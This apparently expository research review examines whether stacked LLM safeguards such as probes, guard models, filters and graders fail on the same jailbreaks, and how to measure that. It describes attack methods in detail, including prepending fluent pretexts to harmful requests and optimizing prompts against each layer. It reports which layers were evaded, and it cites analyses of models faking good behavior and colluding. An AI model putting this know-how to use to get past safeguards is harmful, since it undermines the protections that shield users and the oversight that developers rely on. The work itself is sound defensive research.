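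*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) gives a possible reason. On a set of attack conversations, a probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe and classifier together also had the lowest attack success rate of the combinations tested. The correlation is between scores, while φ counts only misses, but the findings still suggest that a probe can complement a classifier that reads text, even if it adds little to another probe. They don't show whether that holds against an attacker who optimizes against both.

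### Mistakes that different vendors' models share

Even if a developer protects its target model with another company's guard model, both may misread the same request, because language models are trained on overlapping text with similar methods.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often in their errors. More accurate models also did so, even when they shared neither company nor architecture.

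That 60% is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It is not equivalent to a φ of 0.6, because φ measures whether models tend to be wrong on the same questions. A safeguard that lets a harmful request through can be wrong in only one way, so φ is the relevant figure.

Three studies from 2026 report φ itself. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 15 models exam questions and mathematics problems. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained probes on 15 open models to tell true claims from false ones. They counted a case as an error when a probe accepted a false claim, which is the closest of the three studies' errors to a safeguard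 missing an attack.

| Study | Average φ, same family | Average φ, different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, simpler probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, logistic probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Using models from different vendors lowers the correlation between their errors (φ), but most of it remains. Kohli's three most correlated pairs were all models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (0.60). All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent.

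Gorbett and colleagues also calculated whether the lower correlation led to fewer shared errors. With the simpler probe, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in different-family pairs. With the logistic probe, different-family pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn far more from testing a particular pair than from checking who made the models.

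With three or more layers, knowing φ for every pair is not enough to work out how often all the layers miss together. If three layers each miss half of all cases and φ is zero for every pair, all three could miss together on anything from none of the cases to a quarter of them. In a larger test, Chen found that 67 models all got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small number, but the result suggests that every model fails on some problems for a reason the pairwise correlations do not capture.

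Besides shared ancestry, models may make the same mistakes because some items are hard for all of them. Kohli tried to control for difficulty, measured by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about each item, and found that it explained only a small part of why the panel did worse than independent voters would have. However, items that people find clear may still be hard for language models in general. Yang found that difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the correlation among models judging agents' actions, depending on how one measured difficulty and defined a miss. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and traced some of the agreement to flaws in the test rather than in the models.

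These studies used ordinary questions and claims, or prepared agent actions in Yang's case, but not adaptive jailbreaks. They make shared ancestry a plausible cause of shared misses but don't show how large its effect is under attack. A direct test would replace a guard model from the target's family with an equally accurate one from another family. If φ stayed the same, ancestry would be a poor explanation for the shared misses.

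### One definition of harm, training set or grader

If a company's policy omits some kind of harm, every classifier trained on that policy may let it through, even if the classifiers work differently. Mistaken labels can have the same effect. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) used a language model to label the data for training a probe, and excluded passages without a label from both training and evaluation. A probe trained this way can learn the labeling model's mistakes, and a test that uses the same labels will not reveal them. Adding the labeling model to the stack as a second check would then provide less independence than the two different mechanisms suggest, because both could make the same mistakes.

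Shared training examples can also teach layers the same irrelevant cues. The two probes in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack learned from the same pool of text. One was better at telling two harmless collections apart than at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so it had partly learned to recognize where a text came from.

Even so, sharing training data does not always make layers alike. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the probe complemented the text classifiers even though they all learned from the same distribution of examples. When Gorbett and colleagues retrained the two probes in each pair on separate halves of the data, φ fell by only 0.04 for the logistic probes and stayed essentially unchanged for the simpler ones. Both halves used the same definition of a correct answer, though, so the experiment cannot show how a different definition would have affected φ.

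Using the same grader (the model that decides whether an attack succeeded) for two layers can create a correlation that exists only in the measurements. Random grading errors usually make the layers look less alike, but consistent errors on the same kinds of answer make them look more alike. Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader declined to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second grader found that most of these were successful attacks. Counting them all as failures would have raised the correlation between repeated runs of the same attack from 0.62 to 0.69. Using a human annotator's labels for the answers that person had checked lowered it to 0.59. These corrections changed the correlation but left most of it in place.

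### Dung and Mai's comparison of alignment techniques

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask the same question about alignment techniques, methods of training or designing AI systems to avoid causing harm. They are concerned with catastrophe caused by highly capable systems, a much broader problem than jailbreaks.

They consider seven techniques. Three train a model on feedback, which comes from people in RLHF, from another AI system in RLAIF, and from a supervisor weaker than the model in weak-to-strong training. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering, which includes circuit breaking, finds and alters the activations linked to concepts such as honesty. Iterated amplification has a person split hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined result. Scientist AI is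 a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

For each technique, Dung and Mai argued from the literature whether each of seven conditions would leave a non-negligible chance of failure. Their table of results amounts to this:

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat |
|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; debate unclear |
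| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Models learn early to fake good behavior | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehavior | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is no easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
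| Safety training generalizes dangerously | All except Scientist AI |

The three feedback methods share the most weaknesses. RLAIF and weak-to-strong training have the same six, and RLHF has five of them. These methods are also the easiest to add to current models, so a developer who stacks the easiest methods gets the least variety. Debate and representation engineering share only the last weakness in the table. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them.

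This is a conceptual analysis, which they call exploratory. They ran no experiments, and the table weights likely and unlikely conditions equally. Some entries also conflict with the text. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write that AI systems working on separate subtasks may be prone to both. Two techniques that share a weakness can also fail in different cases, so φ cannot be calculated by counting shared weaknesses.

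### Same prompt or same topic?

A stack fails when a single prompt gets past every layer. If one prompt can get ransomware code past a probe and a different prompt can get it past a guard model, both layers are weak on that topic, but the stack may still stop both prompts.

Shared ancestry predicts that safeguards will fail on the same prompt, since the studies of correlated errors tested every model on the same items. Dependence on the target model's opening tokens also predicts this, but only for layers that work through the target's own behavior. Monitors of the same model are more likely to miss the same prompt if an attacker can reshape the model's activations, since an attack on one monitor often fools another. If the layers share a definition of harm that leaves out a topic, they will all miss any prompt on that topic that they have not learned to recognize in some other way.

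Case difficulty may predict only that layers fail on the same topic, not that they fail on the same prompt. If the target model readily produces a certain kind of harmful content, separate attacks on two layers may both succeed on that topic with very different prompts. Similarly, an attacker may be able to fool both a probe and a text classifier on the same topic, but only by different means. A grader that consistently misjudges answers on one subject can also make layers appear to share a weakness there, even when no single prompt gets past them all.

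## How is the independence of layers measured?

The formula for the joint miss rate requires both layers' verdicts on the same prompt. Attacking each layer separately and correlating which harmful requests get through doesn't provide these verdicts, because an adaptive attacker writes a new prompt for each layer. The correlation shows only whether the layers fail on the same topics.

Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that an earlier version of their paper made this mistake by describing defenses that "fail on the same inputs" when each defense had faced different inputs. The current version separates three quantities.

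### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

In jailbreak research, a "behavior" is the underlying harmful request, such as one for ransomware code, whatever prompt the attacker uses to get it answered. Shared vulnerability is the extent to which the same behaviors get past each layer when the attacker writes a separate prompt for each layer. Joint failure is the extent to which two layers miss the same prompts. The assembled-stack residual is the attack success rate when the attacker targets the whole stack as one system.

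An invented example shows how much they can differ. An attacker tries six behaviors against a filter and a guard model, first against each one alone and then against both together. The target model answers any prompt that reaches it.

| Behavior | Prompt written for the filter | Prompt written for the guard | Prompt written for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | passes filter only | passes guard only | passes both |
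| Phishing email | passes filter only | passes guard only | none found |
| Forged invoice | passes filter only | passes guard only | none found |
| Nerve agent | passes neither | passes neither | none found |
| Pipe bomb | passes neither | passes neither | none found |
| Card theft | passes neither | passes neither | none found |

When the two layers are attacked separately, both fail on the same three of the six behaviors, so the correlation between their failures (φ) is 1. On the twelve prompts written for a single layer, each layer misses three, but they never miss the same one, so φ is −0.33. The attack on both layers together succeeds for one of the six behaviors. One would expect half the behaviors to get through based on the separate attacks alone, and none based on the twelve prompts alone.

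The errors can also go the other way. Suppose the two layers are identical copies of one filter. Attack programs search partly at random, so the search against one copy might succeed for ransomware, phishing and the invoice, while the search against the other succeeds for the invoice, the nerve agent and the pipe bomb. Across behaviors φ is −0.33, but across prompts it is 1, because every prompt passes both copies or neither. The second copy adds no protection, so an attack on the pair should succeed for about three of the six behaviors, as an attack on one copy does. The two records suggest that only one would get past the pair, because only the invoice appears in both.

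So none of the three quantities sets a limit on the others. In real stacks, some layers also change the input that later layers receive, so Alotaibi and Ahmed treat a reordered stack as a different system that needs its own test.

### A baseline from the undefended model

Suppose separate attacks on two layers give a correlation (φ) of 0.6 across behaviors. The layers may share a weakness, or the attack may succeed for the same easy behaviors whatever layer it faces. To find out, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack several times against the target model with no safeguards and correlated the runs. This baseline correlation reflects only how consistently the attack succeeds for the same behaviors, since no layer was present.

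The φ for a pair of layers is evidence of a weakness specific to those layers only if it exceeds this baseline. The baseline in their main experiment was 0.62, so a φ of 0.6 would not be evidence of such a weakness. It would not show independence either, because 0.6 is far from zero.

Each search needs its own random seed, the number that determines its random choices. An early version of the experiment reused seeds across layers. If two layers neither block anything nor change the answer, searches with the same seed are identical, so the layers seem to fail together almost perfectly.

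Two runs are not enough for a reliable baseline. On a second target with stronger safety training, the first two runs correlated at 0.50, and no pair of layers exceeded that. After a third run, the average correlation between runs fell to 0.30, and eight pairs of layers exceeded it. But the three estimates behind that average ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, too widely to support a conclusion about any pair. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, found similar instability in attack success rates. They ran four well-known jailbreak methods with five seeds each, and for most combinations of attack, target and grader, the success rate varied by up to 20 percentage points between seeds. They recommend averaging over at least three seeds.

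Randomness in the search also lowers the φ between two layers, just as random errors weaken any correlation. The standard correction divides φ by √(r₁·r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations between repeated attacks on each layer. If φ is 0.5 and both r values are 0.6, the corrected φ is 0.83. Alotaibi and Ahmed got corrected values between 1 and 1.08 for 8 of their 21 pairs. Since no correlation can exceed 1, they take these values only as a sign that the measured φ was already as high as such noisy data allow.

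### Separating case difficulty from shared mechanisms

The baseline shows how much agreement to expect from the attack alone. To estimate how much of a pair's φ comes from case difficulty, Alotaibi and Ahmed fitted a random-intercept model to all their results:

ln( p / (1−p) ) = α_d + u_i

Here p is the probability that an attack on behavior i gets past layer d. The left side converts this probability into a number that is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. The term α_d measures how easily attacks get past layer d overall, and u_i measures how easily attacks on behavior i succeed, whatever the layer. In the model, the u values are random draws from a normal distribution whose spread is estimated from the data.

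In this model, layers share nothing except the behaviors' difficulty, so the φ it predicts for a pair is what difficulty alone would produce. Any excess in the measured φ needs another explanation. For a simple example, suppose half the behaviors have a u of +2, the other half have −2, and two layers both have an α of 0. Each layer then misses 88% of attacks on the easy-to-obtain behaviors and 12% on the others, which gives a predicted φ of 0.58. If the measured φ is 0.65, difficulty leaves only 0.07 unexplained.

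They also estimated the effect of difficulty more directly. They scored each behavior's difficulty by the share of runs in which it succeeded against the undefended model, then calculated how much correlation between layers remained after controlling for this score. Difficulty accounted for 71% of the average correlation in their main experiment by this method, compared with 83% in the fitted model.

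Both methods may remove too much. How readily the undefended target produces something depends on that model, and some layers rely on the same model's behavior. A weakness in the target that makes several layers fail on one behavior may also make that behavior easy to obtain with no layers, in which case the analysis will count the weakness's effect as difficulty.

Agent gates judge proposed actions and have no undefended answer to compare with. Yang instead scored each case's difficulty by the share of other layers that missed it. The score left out both layers in the pair under study, because their joint misses would otherwise raise it. The choice of scoring layers is one reason Yang's estimates of the share attributed to difficulty varied so widely. Under one definition of a miss, adding a layer of fixed rules to the two language-model judges scoring difficulty lowered that share from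 54% to 32%, because the rules' misses are a poor guide to which cases are hard for language models.

Kohli tested how much of the correlation between models' errors comes from item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about each item. Kohli grouped items with similar levels of disagreement, then randomly reassigned each model's errors within each group. This keeps the error rates and the effect of difficulty but removes any other link between models. Over 10,000 shuffles, the average φ was 0.06, compared with 0.39 in the real data, so difficulty measured this way accounts for little of the correlation.

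### Scoring the undefended model on every shared prompt

To measure joint failure on the same prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the final prompts from their eight searches, one against each of the seven layers and one against the undefended model. Each search covered 100 behaviors, giving 800 prompts, and they ran every layer on all of them.

In this test, two layers that do nothing can look as if they share a weakness perfectly. If neither layer blocks any of the prompts, both return the target model's own answer every time and their φ is 1, as happened with two layers in this stack.

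Running the undefended model on the same 800 prompts shows whether a layer has any effect. If the layer's results have a φ of 1 with the undefended model's, it has not changed any outcome. A layer can also block many prompts while preventing little harm. On the second target, a probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but still had a φ of 0.97 with the undefended model, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

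The measurement requires a lot of processing because every layer has to process every other layer's prompts. The researchers did it for only one of their three runs, so there are no repeated runs to compare the joint-failure results with. These results also depend on the mix of prompts. All 800 came from attacks on one layer or none, and prompts written to defeat two layers at once could give a different φ.

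### Errors in grading

All these correlations depend on a grader that labels answers as harmful or not. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent their grader 6,474 pairs of identical queries, with its temperature (the setting for randomness) at zero. In 4.7% of pairs, the two verdicts on whether the attack had succeeded still differed. Two layers that return the same answer could therefore get different labels and seem to fail differently. To prevent this, Alotaibi and Ahmed graded each distinct answer five times and used the majority verdict wherever that answer appeared.

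They also graded one full run twice to see how much of the variation came from the grader. The two sets of labels had an average φ of 0.93, compared with 0.62 between repeated attacks, so most of the variation came from the search. A smaller part came from the target model. When they reran the prompts, 6.3% of the answers changed, even though the layers and the target were the same and the target always chose its most probable next token. Processing prompts in different batches slightly changes the rounding, which can switch the model's choice between two nearly tied tokens and alter the rest of the answer.

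Graders that decline to judge some answers cause a more systematic error. Most of the answers that Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader declined to judge were responses to the strongest attack, and most were harmful. Counting them as failed attacks would have lowered the measured attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most layers, but not for the guard model, which blocked nearly everything before it reached the grader. This would have distorted the comparison between layers as well as the overall success rates.

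A grader can also fail to recognize a successful attack. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight models grade the same 900 answers, and the share they labeled as compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On another 900 answers, the small model Llama-3.1-8B never used that label, yet it agreed with the reference grader on 78% because most were clear refusals. It and other small graders tended to label compliant answers as evasive, especially when the harmful content was presented as fiction or a historical account. With such a grader, every layer would seem to stop attacks of those kinds. Counting how often a grader uses each label reveals the problem at no cost.

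*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared graders with human majority votes on 596 answers. Three general chat models flagged 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. A purpose-built classifier flagged 97%, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Adding one refusal sentence to the start of a harmful answer changed the chat models' verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases. A test graded by a chat model could therefore make a refusal-priming prompt seem effective when the target apologizes and then answers anyway.

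Repeated grading reduces random errors, but the voting rule affects the result. When Monteuuis and colleagues required ten harmful verdicts out of ten, the attack success rate was 12 to 24 points lower than with a single verdict. The rule made no difference when their graders ran at temperature zero. Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader gave varying verdicts even at zero, so a team should check its own grader before relying on one verdict.

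Using more models does not remove errors that they share. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a panel of ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, so even a unanimous verdict needs checking against human labels. Human labels have limits too. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, one author labeled 618 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts and counted 494 successful attacks, while the automated graders counted 402. On answers where the grader's five votes had split, the author and the grader agreed no better than chance.

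### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Once a team has reliable miss rates on shared cases, it can express them as a number of layers. Yang's measure is the number of independent layers that would give the joint miss rate of the stack, if each missed cases at the stack's average rate:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁·p₂). Suppose two layers each miss 10% and jointly miss 5%. Then g is 0.10 and

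n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.10) = 2.996 / 2.303 = 1.3

The pair protects as much as 1.3 independent layers (n = 1.3). Each layer misses 10% of cases, so their joint miss rate would be 1% if they failed independently (n = 2) and 10% if they missed exactly the same cases (n = 1).

The minimum is higher when the layers have different miss rates. A stack cannot miss more than its best layer misses alone, so n has a floor:

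floor = ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(g)

For layers that miss 10% and 20%, the floor is 1.18. If such a pair jointly misses 8%, n is 1.29, almost the same as in the first example, although the layers are much closer to complete overlap. Yang therefore also calculates how far n lies between the floor and the number of layers:

(n − floor) / (number of layers − floor)

This value is 0.30 for the first pair and 0.14 for the second, on a scale from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (independence). n can be nearly useless if one layer is very weak. For example, if one layer misses 86% of cases and the other misses 10%, n can't fall below about 1.88, so even complete overlap looks like nearly two independent layers.

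The value of n also doesn't measure how good the layers are. Two independent layers that each miss 90% of harmful cases have an n of 2 but together let 81% through, so n should always be reported with the joint miss rate.

Kohli uses a different count, the effective sample size, for panels of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ̄:

k / (1 + (k−1)·φ̄)

The effective sample size formula gives 2.2 for Kohli's nine judges. For the pair that jointly misses 5%, φ is 0.44 and the formula gives 1.38, close to Yang's count of 1.30. But effective sample size measures how much information a panel gains by combining its judges' votes, while a stack lets a harmful case through only if every layer misses it. Yang's count therefore uses the observed joint miss rate directly.

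### Layers that almost never fail

Correlation becomes harder to measure as the layers get better. The formula for φ divides by the standard deviation of each layer's misses. If a layer misses nothing during a test, its standard deviation is zero and φ is undefined. If it misses only a few cases, a single case can change φ substantially. Suppose two layers each miss 2 of 100 behaviors. If they share no misses, φ is −0.02. If they share one, it is 0.49, and if they share both, it is 1.

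Alotaibi and Ahmed had this problem with their guard model, which let through about 1% of attacks on the second target. Three comparisons between repeated runs gave correlations of −0.01, −0.01 and 0.70.

Counting joint misses directly requires a large number of test cases. Two independent layers that each miss 1% of harmful cases would both miss one in 10,000. A test would need about 30,000 harmful cases with no joint misses to show with 95% confidence that the joint rate is no higher than that. Even ruling out a correlation (φ) of 0.1 between the layers' misses would take about 2,700 cases with no joint misses.

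A test that finds no joint misses can only set a lower limit on Yang's count. None of the 129 harmful actions in one set got past both the fixed rules and any one of the judges. If two layers each missed 10% of actions, such a result would still be consistent with a joint miss rate of up to 2.8% (the upper end of a 95% interval). The count would then be at least 1.55, which is compatible with independence but also with substantial overlap.

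Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and there is no other evidence of its reliability, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 is only 50%. They concluded that directly measuring the dependence between redundant programs has the same problem, because a test would have to observe joint failures that almost never happen. The calculation also assumes that future use resembles the test, which is not the case when an attacker chooses the inputs.

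Researchers can get more failures by testing a weaker system. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weakly trained model as their main target, and they repeated the stack test without the guard model so that it could show failures in the other six layers. These changes make φ measurable, but only for the weakened system. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe measuring correlation between effective safeguards as an open problem.

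Another option is to correlate the layers' scores instead of their misses, as Anthropic did in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. This correlation can be calculated even if no attack succeeds, because every case has a score. However, two classifiers may give different scores to typical attacks and still both miss the few that matter most.

For one special kind of stack, there is a way to avoid measuring the correlation. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex component A backed up by a component B so simple that it may have no faults at all. They had in mind nuclear shutdown systems such as the one at Sizewell B in England, where a hard-wired backup supports about 100,000 lines of software. If B is perfect, the pair never fails. If B is imperfect, the worst case is that it fails whenever A does. Therefore

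P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

The probabilities can be multiplied here because whether B is perfect does not depend on which case arrives. If A fails once in 1,000 cases and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the pair fails at most once in 100,000 cases. The argument could apply to a simple rule that prevents an agent from ever calling a particular tool, but not to a classifier that has to recognize harmful meaning, since nobody can plausibly claim that such a classifier is perfect. The argument also assumes that cases are random. If an attacker can make A fail every time, the only remaining protection is the 99% chance that B is perfect.

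### A protocol for testing a stack

These methods suggest the following procedure:

1. Before testing, write down the target model, the layers and their order, the behaviors, the attack budget and which pairs to compare. Set each layer's blocking threshold on ordinary requests that are not in the test. Decide what counts as a miss, including whether a referral to a human reviewer does.
2. Attack the undefended model at least three times with different seeds, and run it on harmless requests too. If almost no attacks succeed, or the model refuses almost every harmless request, the correlation tests will tell the team very little. Otherwise, calculate the baseline correlation.
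3. Check the grader against human labels and count how often it uses each label. Grade each distinct answer several times, and send any that the grader declines to judge to a second grader.
4. Attack each layer separately, with new seeds and the same number of runs. Compare each pair's φ across behaviors with the baseline, then estimate how much of it case difficulty explains.
5. Run every layer and the undefended model on all the prompts that these attacks produced. Report the joint miss rates, φ, and the number of multiplication-equivalent layers with its floor, with a margin of error for each.
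6. Attack the assembled stack as one system. If almost nothing gets through, repeat the attack without the strongest layer. Compare the result with the best single layer, and measure the assembled stack's false refusals directly.
7. Repeat the attacks with a method that works differently, since a layer may stop one kind of attack and miss another.
8. Record which model version produced each answer. In Yang's study, the provider answered 50 of 112 batches for one judge with a different version from the one requested, usually without any other sign of the change.

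The searches take most of the computation. Alotaibi and Ahmed's main attack evaluated 1.73 million candidate prompts, and their second method, which used a language model to rewrite prompts, evaluated 57,600. A team that cannot run the whole procedure should prioritize attacking the assembled stack, because testing the layers separately cannot replace that measurement.

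## Do safeguards around one model fail together?

In the seven-layer stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, most layers tended to fail on the same harmful requests. But repeated attacks on the target model without safeguards also tended to succeed on the same requests, with about as much overlap, so the overlap between layers is not evidence that any two of them share a weakness. The paper first appeared in August 2026 and was heavily revised in November. The results below come from the revision, except where the two versions are compared.

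### Seven layers, two targets and 100 behaviors

The main target was Vicuna-7B, a 2023 chat model with weak safety training. The second was Llama-2-7b-chat, a Meta model of the same size and year that refuses far more readily. The researchers placed seven safeguards around each target: a likelihood filter, a guard model, a refusal-priming prompt, a vote over four perturbed copies, two activation probes and a simple statistic that flags unusual tokens without using a model. One probe read a middle step of the target's computation and the other read an early step. The researchers set thresholds for the filter, the token statistic and the probes that were meant to block 1% of 805 ordinary instructions.

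The main attack builds each prompt from a pool of 30 fluent sentences that set up a scene or a pretext, then adds the harmful request, unchanged, at the end. It keeps 24 candidate prompts at a time and recombines the best of them over 30 generations. Against a filter or a probe, it ranks every candidate the layer lets through above every candidate the layer blocks. Against a layer that changes how the target answers, it searches for prompts that work on the changed system.

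The researchers ran this attack three times, with new random seeds, on the 100 harmful behaviors in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Each time, they attacked the undefended target and each layer separately. On Vicuna, the attack succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard and 3% against the guard model. The vote over copies lowered the rate to 65%. Against each of the other five layers, the rate stayed between 72% and 75%, so they gave no measurable protection from this attack.

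### Fifteen pairs and a baseline of 0.62

Without the guard model, the stack has fifteen pairs of layers. On Vicuna, their failure correlations (φ) across behaviors ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Repeated attacks on the undefended model had a correlation of 0.620, so the correlations between layers don't on their own show that the layers have much the same weaknesses. Ten pairs were below this baseline, and five were above it by at most 0.026.

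A difference of 0.026 is too small to mean anything here. The three estimates behind the baseline ranged from 0.564 to 0.658, and the 95% interval for a pair in a single run was typically about 0.34 wide. When the human annotator's labels replaced the grader's, no pair exceeded the baseline.

The layers are still far from independent. The attack got past the middle probe on 73% of attempts and the early probe on 75%. If these successes were independent, it would beat both probes on about 55% of behaviors, but the correlation between them (φ = 0.646) implies about 67%. The six layers without the guard also agreed strongly as a group, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 0 means they are independent and 1 means they always agree.

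The experiment can't trace this dependence to particular pairs of mechanisms. The two probes had the highest φ, as might be expected of similar detectors that read the same model and were trained on the same examples. But the likelihood filter and the refusal-priming prompt, which work in completely different ways, still had a φ of 0.627. If shared mechanisms were the main cause, the gap in φ between the two pairs should be much larger.

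The six pairs that include the guard model had very low correlations (φ between 0.014 and 0.110), but this isn't good evidence of independence because only 9 of 300 attacks got past the guard. When one layer misses 3% of cases and another misses 72%, φ cannot exceed about 0.11, even if the second layer misses every case the first one misses. The guard and the likelihood filter reached that maximum, so their low φ is compatible with complete overlap. Nine successes are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

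### How much case difficulty explains

Some behaviors were much easier to obtain than others, whichever layer the attack faced. Alotaibi and Ahmed fitted a statistical model to the Vicuna results. If a layer lets through half of the attacks on a behavior of average difficulty, their model predicts that it lets through 94% of attacks on a behavior one standard deviation easier and 6% of attacks on one a standard deviation harder.

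On Vicuna, controlling for difficulty, as measured on the undefended model, lowered the average φ of the fifteen pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounts for 71% of the correlation. On Llama-2, the average fell from 0.285 to 0.187, so difficulty accounts for only 34%.

The remaining correlation was almost the same on both targets (0.17 and 0.19), so the lower share is little evidence that shared mechanisms matter more on the model with better safety training. The shares differed mainly because the total correlation did. The undefended attack succeeded on about 15 of the 100 behaviors on Llama-2, compared with 74 on Vicuna, and with so few successes the Llama-2 results varied greatly from run to run.

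Part of the remainder may also be difficulty that the control missed. The control sorts behaviors into only four levels, by how many of three runs against the undefended model succeeded, and behaviors at the same level may still differ in difficulty. After controlling for difficulty, the highest φ on Vicuna was 0.268, for the two probes, and the lowest was 0.002, for the middle probe and the vote over copies. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so a developer could not safely choose layers by ranking pairs on φ.

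### Four layers that left the target's answers unchanged

All these correlations are across behaviors. The table shows how each layer did on Vicuna when tested on the same 800 prompts, collected from all the searches.

| Layer | Prompts that got the target's own answer | φ with the undefended model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 800 | 1.00 | 73.5% |
| Early probe | 800 | 1.00 | 73.5% |
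| Token statistic | 793 | 0.98 | 72.8% |
| Middle probe | 770 | 0.94 | 71.1% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 3 | 0.65 | 71.3% |
| Vote over copies | 0 | 0.44 | 57.0% |
| Guard model | 14 | 0.07 | 1.4% |

Four of the seven layers let the target model's own answer through on nearly every attack prompt, so their results correlate almost perfectly with each other.

This inactivity explains nearly all the correlations on shared prompts. An inactive layer behaves like the undefended model, so its φ with any other layer is close to the undefended model's φ with that layer. Treating these two values as equal predicted φ to within 0.04 for 18 of the 21 pairs. The other three pairs were those among the priming prompt, the vote and the guard, the only layers that changed many answers. Their correlations were lower than predicted, by at most 0.055.

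Prompts also seemed to transfer easily between layers. Excluding the guard, a prompt worked 71.7% of the time against the layer it was written for and 69.5% of the time against the others. This is weaker evidence than usual that an attack on one defense also defeats the rest, because most of the layers here gave the search nothing to adapt to.

The result depends on the thresholds. Stricter settings would make the filter, the probes and the token statistic block more prompts, but would also cause more false refusals. Their correlations might then indicate something about how they work.

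The result also depends on the target model. On Llama-2, the token statistic blocked 295 of the 800 prompts, including many that would have worked. The statistic is computed without the target model, so the difference must come from the prompts that the searches produced for Llama-2.

Taking a majority vote over copies of a prompt with random typos may have made attacks on Llama-2 more successful. On 100 prompts written to defeat the vote, the attack succeeded 53% of the time with the vote and 42% without it, although chance could explain the gap. The vote could have this effect if the typos disrupt the model's refusal instead of the jailbreak, because most copies would then get a harmful answer. On Vicuna, the vote reduced the success rate of such prompts from 74% to 60%.

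### A good detector that blocked no attack

The middle probe was a good detector on ordinary prompts. Its AUROC on the benchmark was 0.93, meaning a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen benign one 93% of the time. But on Vicuna it blocked none of the 300 prompts written to get past it.

These results are compatible because the AUROC measures how well the probe ranks unmodified requests, and the attack modified them. The attack lowered a request's score by 66 points on average, and even the highest-scoring attack prompt, at −10.5, fell below the probe's threshold of −5.2.

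This probe blocked only 30 of the 700 shared prompts that came from the other searches, which took no account of it. A few fluent sentences in front of the request were usually enough to hide it. The probes in Bailey and colleagues' experiments did much better against jailbreaks not aimed at them, so the failure here is probably due to this probe and its training data as well as to the method.

The middle probe's blocks on Llama-2 prevented almost nothing. In the run the researchers examined, the search found no prompt that evaded the probe for 48 of the 100 behaviors, but the attack on the undefended model had succeeded on only one of those 48.

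Other work suggests that probes often detect simpler features than harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *False Sense of Security* that simple methods based on short word sequences detected malicious requests about as well as probes did. In controlled tests, the probes had learned trigger words and the typical form of an instruction. Alotaibi and Ahmed's early probe fits this pattern. Its AUROC was 0.87 for telling two harmless collections apart but only 0.64 for detecting harm. The high φ between the two probes may therefore partly reflect sensitivity to topic or style.

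A larger target model does not necessarily solve the problem. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) describes tests of a probe that detects high-stakes conversations from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, a model ten times the size of Vicuna. The probe had an average AUROC of 0.91 on unfamiliar datasets. GPT-5, which had no access to the probe's internals, then wrote examples to fool it. At most 20% of the first batch succeeded, but more than 60% did once GPT-5 could learn from earlier results.

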